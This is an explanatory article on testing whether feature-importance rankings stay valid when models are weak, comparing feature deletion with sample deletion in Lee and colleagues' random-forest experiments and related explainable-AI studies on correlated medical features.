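Deleting training samples leaves the test inputs intact, so strange inputs cannot cause a drop in accuracy. But the model retrained on the remaining samples learns from a different mix than the one it is tested on. Suppose two classes are equally common, and a worthless ranking lists every sample of one class before any of the other. Deleting the top half leaves a single class, so the new model predicts that class every time. Its accuracy falls to 50%, whereas deleting a random half might barely affect accuracy.

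This ranking would easily beat a random baseline even though it contains no information about which individual samples matter. Random rectangles had a similar advantage over random pixels in ROAR. A fairer baseline deletes random samples but takes the same number from each class as the ranking does.

In both designs, a retrained model can learn from the pattern of deletions, but the resulting biases are opposite. In ROAR, the test images have the same kind of gaps as the training images, so any label information in the gaps keeps accuracy high and makes a good ranking look bad. Deleting training samples can leave a false pattern, such as "no" never appearing in a contradiction. The unaltered test samples don't follow that pattern, so accuracy falls and the ranking looks better than it should.

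## Feature deletion and sample deletion compared on the same data

Medical researchers often have too few patients, or too few measurements per patient, to train an accurate model. Many of them require high accuracy before they will discuss feature importance. Lee and colleagues challenged this rule in their 2024 preprint by deleting features and samples from the same datasets. They concluded that a weak model's feature ranking can still be valid if the model is weak because it has too few features, but not if it has too few samples.

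### Lowering accuracy on purpose

Lee and colleagues delete the top-ranked features and retrain, as ROAR does. ROAR uses the resulting fall in accuracy to judge the ranking, so a large fall counts in favour of the explanation method. Lee and colleagues instead lower accuracy deliberately to test the ranking's stability. They do this by deleting either features or samples, and compare how much the ranking changes in each case.

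The experiment works as follows:

1. Train random forests on 100 bootstraps (random resamples of the full dataset), and average the AUC and the features' ranks by Gini importance.
2. Halve the number of samples (data cutting) or the number of features, starting with the most important (feature cutting).
3. Train again in the same way, and compare the new ranking with the original.
4. Keep halving. If the AUC changes by more than 0.05 between two steps, add a step halfway between them.
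5. Stop when the AUC falls below 0.55, close to guessing, or when too few samples remain for every test set to contain both classes.

They measure the change in the ranking with Spearman's correlation, the difference in ranks, Canberra distance and Bray–Curtis distance. Canberra distance divides each feature's change in rank by the sum of its old and new ranks, so changes near the top count more. Swapping ranks 1 and 2 adds 0.67 to the distance, while swapping 19 and 20 adds only 0.05. Bray–Curtis distance divides the total change in rank by the sum of all the ranks. These measures overlap heavily, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent measures would be.

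Deleting features and deleting samples produce models with different AUCs, so Lee and colleagues fit a linear regression to estimate how much stability differs between the two methods at the same AUC.

### Synthetic data

Each of the three synthetic datasets has 10,000 samples and 20 independent features with values between 0 and 1. The label is 1 if a weighted sum of the features passes a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The weights are proportional to 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, so the correct ranking is known. The datasets differ in their thresholds, which make about 51%, 25% or 75% of the labels positive.

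Under data cutting, the ranking changed slowly while the AUC was above about 0.8 and quickly below that. Under feature cutting, stability had no clear relationship with AUC, and the order of the remaining features was about as stable at an AUC of 0.6 to 0.7 as at the start. Feature cutting did significantly better on every dataset and every measure.

However, the two cuts differed greatly in size. In one comparison, Lee and colleagues set a forest trained on 10 samples (AUC 0.68) against one trained with 10 features (AUC 0.62). Because the labels contain no noise, a forest can predict fairly well from very few samples, so lowering its AUC requires extreme sample deletion. Ten samples are, unsurprisingly, too few to rank 20 features. Most weak medical models are a much less extreme case, with hundreds of patients and noisy labels.

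Lee and colleagues also looked at the importance scores behind the ranks. With few samples, the scores varied widely between bootstraps, and the gap between strong and weak features shrank. With few features, most features adjacent in the ranking still had significantly different scores.

### Biomedical data

The results on six public medical datasets were mixed, but in all six the feature importance ranking moved further from the original as the AUC fell, whether the fall came from deleting features or deleting samples.

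| Dataset | Samples | More stable under | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflammatory bowel disease | 1,569 | Data cutting | Yes |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 1,151 | Data cutting | No |
| Survival after chest surgery | 470 | Data cutting | No |
| Heart failure | 299 | Feature cutting | No |
| Heart abnormality | 267 | Feature cutting | Yes |
| Breast cancer | 198 | Feature cutting | No |

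Data cutting works better on the three largest datasets, and feature cutting works better on the three smallest. This fits the idea that sample size matters, because halving a small dataset soon leaves too few cases to rank anything. But if size made no difference, this exact split would still occur by chance one time in 20.

Lee and colleagues suspected that correlated features were putting feature cutting at a disadvantage. To test this, they deleted the weaker of any two features whose correlation exceeded a set limit, and repeated the experiment at several limits. They left out the heart failure data, which had few correlations. The other five datasets and four measures gave 20 coefficients for the effect of the limit, and in 16 of them feature cutting improved relative to data cutting as correlated features were removed. In the bowel disease data, where data cutting had been clearly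 better, the difference shrank.

The 20 coefficients are not independent, because each dataset contributes four measures of the same rankings. If they were independent and equally likely to go either way, 16 or more would favour feature cutting only about 0.6% of the time. Deleting correlated features also leaves fewer features to rank. In the four cases that went the other way, Lee and colleagues found the same pattern until the limit reached 0.3, when too few features remained. The evidence supports correlation as a confound, but it comes from only five datasets.

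The version that Lee and colleagues published in *IEEE Access* in October 2025 covers four biomedical datasets instead of the preprint's six but makes a stronger claim, that rankings stayed stable under feature removal in both synthetic and real data. Since the preprint's six datasets split evenly, the result for four of them depends heavily on which four they are. The Italian co-authors' laboratory, the Systems Biology and Bioinformatics Group, is more cautious in its announcement, *New article published on IEEE Access*. It writes that a shortage of features preserves validity "to a much greater extent" than a shortage of samples.

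### The probability argument

Lee and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation. They use the synthetic model with features that are either 0 or 1, and compare two features, i and j, where j has the larger weight. Most samples contain no information about which of the two matters more, because the other features determine the label. A sample is informative only if the other features' total crosses the threshold when j's weight is added but not when i's is.

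For example, suppose the threshold is 0.50, the other features add up to 0.42, and the weights of i and j are 0.05 and 0.10. If only i is present, the total is 0.47 and the label is 0. If only j is present, the total is 0.52 and the label is 1.

To learn the order of the two features, the model needs at least one borderline sample with only i present and at least one with only j present. If the training set contains d borderline samples, the probability that it has both kinds is

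g = 1 − 2(3/4)^d + (1/2)^d

Each of the four combinations of i and j is equally likely, so a given kind is missing with probability (3/4)^d. The last term corrects for double-counting the cases in which both kinds are missing. The value of g is 0.125 when d = 2 and about 0.89 when d = 10.

Lee and colleagues assume that the share of borderline samples roughly equals the gap between the two features' weights. With 20 features whose weights add up to 1, the weights of neighbouring features differ by 1/210. Under this assumption, 100 random training samples have about a 1% chance of containing the information needed to order two neighbours, and 1,000 samples have about a 48% chance. For the strongest and weakest features, the chance with 100 samples is about 81%.

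The formula does not include the number of features available to the model. Lee and colleagues infer that deleting features lowers accuracy but leaves enough information to rank the remaining features.

This inference assumes that the features are independent, so that no remaining feature can stand in for a deleted one, and that the model can identify the borderline samples. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their probability is a maximum, because it assumes either that the model has already learned the other features' weights or that the informative samples match on all the other features. Deleting features undermines both conditions. The borderline samples are still in the dataset, but the model doesn't receive the deleted values that made them borderline, even though those values still affect the labels.

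Lee and colleagues' estimate of the share of borderline samples is also rough. They treat the weighted sum as evenly spread between 0 and 1, although they show in their appendix that it clusters around 0.5. With 20 features and a threshold of 0.5, borderline samples are about three times as common as they assume. This makes the sample sizes above too pessimistic, but it doesn't change the conclusion that more samples help.

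By the same reasoning, class balance should affect which ranks are easiest to determine. When positive cases are rare, as in most medical data, the threshold is high. Only a large weight then brings the borderline region close to the crowded middle of the distribution, so important features should be easier to tell apart than unimportant ones. The synthetic dataset with 25% positive labels loosely fits this prediction, since its top five features had higher importance scores and the rest had lower ones.

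### A linear example

A linear model shows where the argument is correct and where it is incomplete. Suppose y = 3a + 2b + c + noise, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and we rank the features' importance by their fitted coefficients. The correct order is a, b, c.

First, suppose the features are independent. With n samples, each coefficient's standard error is about the noise's standard deviation divided by √n. The table shows the approximate chance that the fitted model puts c above b. Accuracy here is the share of the variation in y that the model explains in new samples.

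| Samples | Features | Standard deviation of noise | Accuracy | Chance that b and c are in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | a, b, c | 5 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 100 | a, b, c | 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 25 | a, b, c | 5 | 23% | 24% |
| 16 | a, b, c | 5 | 13% | 29% |
| 400 | b, c | 5 | 12% | 0.8% |
| 400 | a, b, c | 20 | 2% | 24% |

Dropping feature a lowers accuracy about as much as cutting the data from 400 samples to 16, but the ranking error rate is 0.8% in the first case and 29% in the second. This supports Lee and colleagues' main conclusion for independent features. Dropping a still makes the ranking slightly worse, because its contribution to y becomes extra noise and raises the error rate from 0.2% to 0.8%.

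Now suppose a and c have a correlation of 0.8, while b is independent of both. When the analyst drops a and refits the model, c accounts for the part of a that it predicts, so c's coefficient rises from 1 to 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, well above b's 2. Collecting more samples can't prevent this and only makes c more likely to rank first.

Correlation also makes the ranking less stable when the analyst deletes samples, because the model divides importance between a and c less reliably. With 400 samples and all three features, the chance of misordering b and c rises from 0.2% to about 2%. Removing correlated features before the experiment should therefore help both designs, but it helps feature deletion more.

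### Is the new order an error?

Whether c's rise above b is a mistake depends on what the ranking is meant to describe. The new ranking correctly describes the new model, which relies on c more than on b. The new coefficient is also correct about the task, but it measures what c adds when only b is known, whereas the original measured what c adds when both a and b are known.

The new order is wrong if the researcher wants to know which feature has the larger effect on y. Suppose a is a protein that causes a disease, b is another cause, and c is a substance that mostly rises and falls with a. Without a in the data, a researcher who followed the ranking would target c because of *omitted-variable bias*, even though changing b would do twice as much good.

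A catalogue of explanation tests from DFKI, a German AI research centre, is more critical of rank changes. It treats a large change after a removal as a sign that the model now relies on redundant features instead, and therefore that the explanation method is not robust and may not reflect the true reasons for a prediction. That diagnosis is wrong for the linear example, where the coefficients describe each model exactly and the ranking changes because the model changes.

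The catalogue's test comes from *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods* (Salih, Boscolo Galazzo and colleagues, 2023), which uses nearly the same procedure as feature cutting. Salih and colleagues repeatedly delete the top feature, retrain the model, and rank the remaining features again with SHAP. They summarise the changes in ranking as a rate between 0 (no change) and 1, and attribute a high rate to correlated features.

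They applied this to nine highly correlated heart measurements from 2,000 people in UK Biobank, a large health study, using models that predicted each person's sex. One measurement, the volume of the full left ventricle, came last of nine in one SHAP ranking but first of six after three others were removed. It rose because those three were no longer included, not because it had become more informative about sex.

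When Salih and colleagues replaced the nine measurements with four uncorrelated combinations, four of the five types of model produced identical rankings. This is better evidence for the role of correlation than the rank changes alone, because the replacement removes the suspected cause. They also built a revised ranking in which features score higher the sooner they reach the top as others are removed. The revised ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the order of the known differences between men and women, compared with 0.38 for the SHAP ranking. That benchmark uses each measurement separately, so it favours a method that gives credit to features whose importance is masked by correlated features.

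A ranking can also pass the stability test without describing the model well. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Dependent Features* (Salih, 2024) proposed a score that combines each feature's slope when it is the only predictor of the target with its slopes when it predicts or is predicted by other features. On four datasets, this score's movement rate ranged from 0.05 to 0.23, compared with 0.18 to 0.36 for SHAP.

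Part of that advantage is built in, because the slope of a feature fitted on its own can't change when the analyst deletes a different feature. In the linear example with correlated a and c, these slopes are 3.8 for a, 2 for b and 3.4 for c. By this measure c ranks above b both before and after the analyst deletes a, even though b's coefficient in the full model is twice c's.

Correlation is a greater problem in practice than in the experiment. Lee and colleagues could remove correlated features because every feature was in their table. The features missing from a real model are measurements that nobody took, so the analyst can't check how strongly they correlate with the ones in the table. Disease severity, for example, tends to correlate with almost every blood test. The condition that makes missing features harmless is therefore hardest to verify when a researcher would want to rely on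 it.

### The reference ranking and the choice of model

The correct order is unknown for the biomedical datasets, so Lee and colleagues use the ranking from the full data as the reference. That reference may be partly noise because it is based on 198 patients.

This problem affects the two designs differently. Data cutting removes some of the patients used to produce the original ranking, so chance errors in that ranking can show up as changes. Feature cutting keeps every patient, so the same chance patterns remain. If the three columns in the linear example happen to be exactly uncorrelated in a sample of 25, dropping a doesn't change the coefficients of b and c. In the 24% of cases where b and c start in the wrong order, they stay in that order, which counts as perfect stability under feature cutting. The comparison on real data is therefore somewhat biased towards feature cutting, which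 makes its failure to outperform data cutting on three of the six datasets more striking.

A fairer design would split the patients in half, compute the reference ranking on one half, and apply both feature deletion and sample deletion to the other. With a small dataset, this leaves little data for either step. Each half of the breast cancer data, for example, would have 99 patients, about 23 of them positive.

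The tests between neighbouring features can also find small differences statistically significant. Across 100 bootstraps, an average difference of a fifth of its standard deviation is enough. A significant result shows that the difference is consistent when the same patients are resampled, but it might not be consistent in new patients. A clear difference also doesn't establish the right order. After a is deleted, c and b have clearly different coefficients, but in the opposite order from before.

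The regression that compares the two types of deletion also assumes linear relationships, although the synthetic results bend sharply at an AUC of about 0.8. Lee and colleagues reduce this problem on real data by dropping results outside the range that both types of deletion reached.

They tested only random forests, which may be unusually favourable. In Salih and colleagues' experiment, all five types of model were about 84% accurate, but the movement rate was 0.14 for the random forest and between 0.43 and 0.58 for the others. Each tree in a forest depends on different random choices, so correlated features tend to share the credit, which could make the forest's ranking change less when one of them is removed. Salih (2024), in *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, also found that the choice of model and correlations between features strongly affected SHAP and LIME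 in a study of heart attack patients.

Gini importance is biased towards features with many split points, which matters in medical tables because they often mix yes-or-no features with continuous ones. The experiment with a known answer couldn't reveal this bias because its synthetic features all have the same range.

The University of Padua's repository lists no Scopus citations for the published paper by Lee and colleagues. Salih and colleagues' earlier work is the closest outside evidence, but it covers only feature deletion.

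### Whether low accuracy invalidates a ranking

In *Application of machine learning models on predicting the length of hospital stay*, Lai, Mok and colleagues (2024) cautioned that feature importance is unsuitable for clinical conclusions unless accuracy is close to 100%. They used about 7,600 records of patients with hip fractures to predict hospital stays of more than 21 days. Their best model was 79% accurate, and the type of hospital and the patient's mental state were among its most important features.

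That standard is too strict because, in the linear example, a model that explains only 35% of the variation still orders b and c correctly 99.8% of the time. It is also too lenient, since models A and B in the blood pressure example both predict perfectly, yet their faithful rankings put the two weight columns in opposite orders. In *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, Del Giudice (2024) argues more generally that confusing prediction with explanation can seriously distort scientific conclusions.

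Low accuracy can still be a useful sign that feature importance is unreliable. Chen, Ooi and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between prediction accuracy and feature importance reliability*, predicted a range of human traits from brain scans and found that feature importance was much more reliable for the traits their models predicted more accurately. This is compatible with the results of Lee and colleagues, who lower accuracy for a single target by deleting data, whereas Chen and colleagues compare targets that differ in how predictable they are.

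A target can also be hard to predict because its measurements are noisy, a cause that Lee and colleagues leave out when they choose between missing features and missing samples. *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions* compares how well a model predicts 36 behavioural measures with how consistent each measure is when the same people take the test twice. Noise can also affect a ranking. In the last row of the linear table, quadrupling the noise with 400 samples produces the same 24% error rate as cutting the data to 25 samples, even though no feature is missing.

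Chen and colleagues also proved that importance scores must be reliable to be accurate, but that reliable scores can still be inaccurate. Neither deleting features nor deleting samples can therefore establish that a ranking is correct.

Lee and colleagues give two pieces of advice to researchers with weak models. The first is to delete increasing shares of the samples and measure the model's accuracy each time. If accuracy holds steady under small cuts and falls only under large ones, they conclude that the model probably lacks features rather than samples, so its feature ranking may still be valid.

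This check takes little compute and can expose a severe shortage of data. But one would also expect accuracy to plateau if the target is noisy or the model is too simple, and ranking the features may take more data than predicting the target. In the linear table, cutting the samples from 400 to 100 lowers accuracy only from 35% to 33% but raises the chance of misordering b and c from 0.2% to 8%. Researchers should therefore track both accuracy and the ranking as they delete samples.

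The second piece of advice is to test whether important features score significantly higher than the others instead of only ranking them. This is sound advice for accurate models too. The test has to account for the chance selection of patients if its result is to hold beyond the study, and a t-test across 100 bootstraps of the same data does not do this. Even a valid test would cover only the features in the table, and would not show how the order would change if the analyst could add the missing ones.
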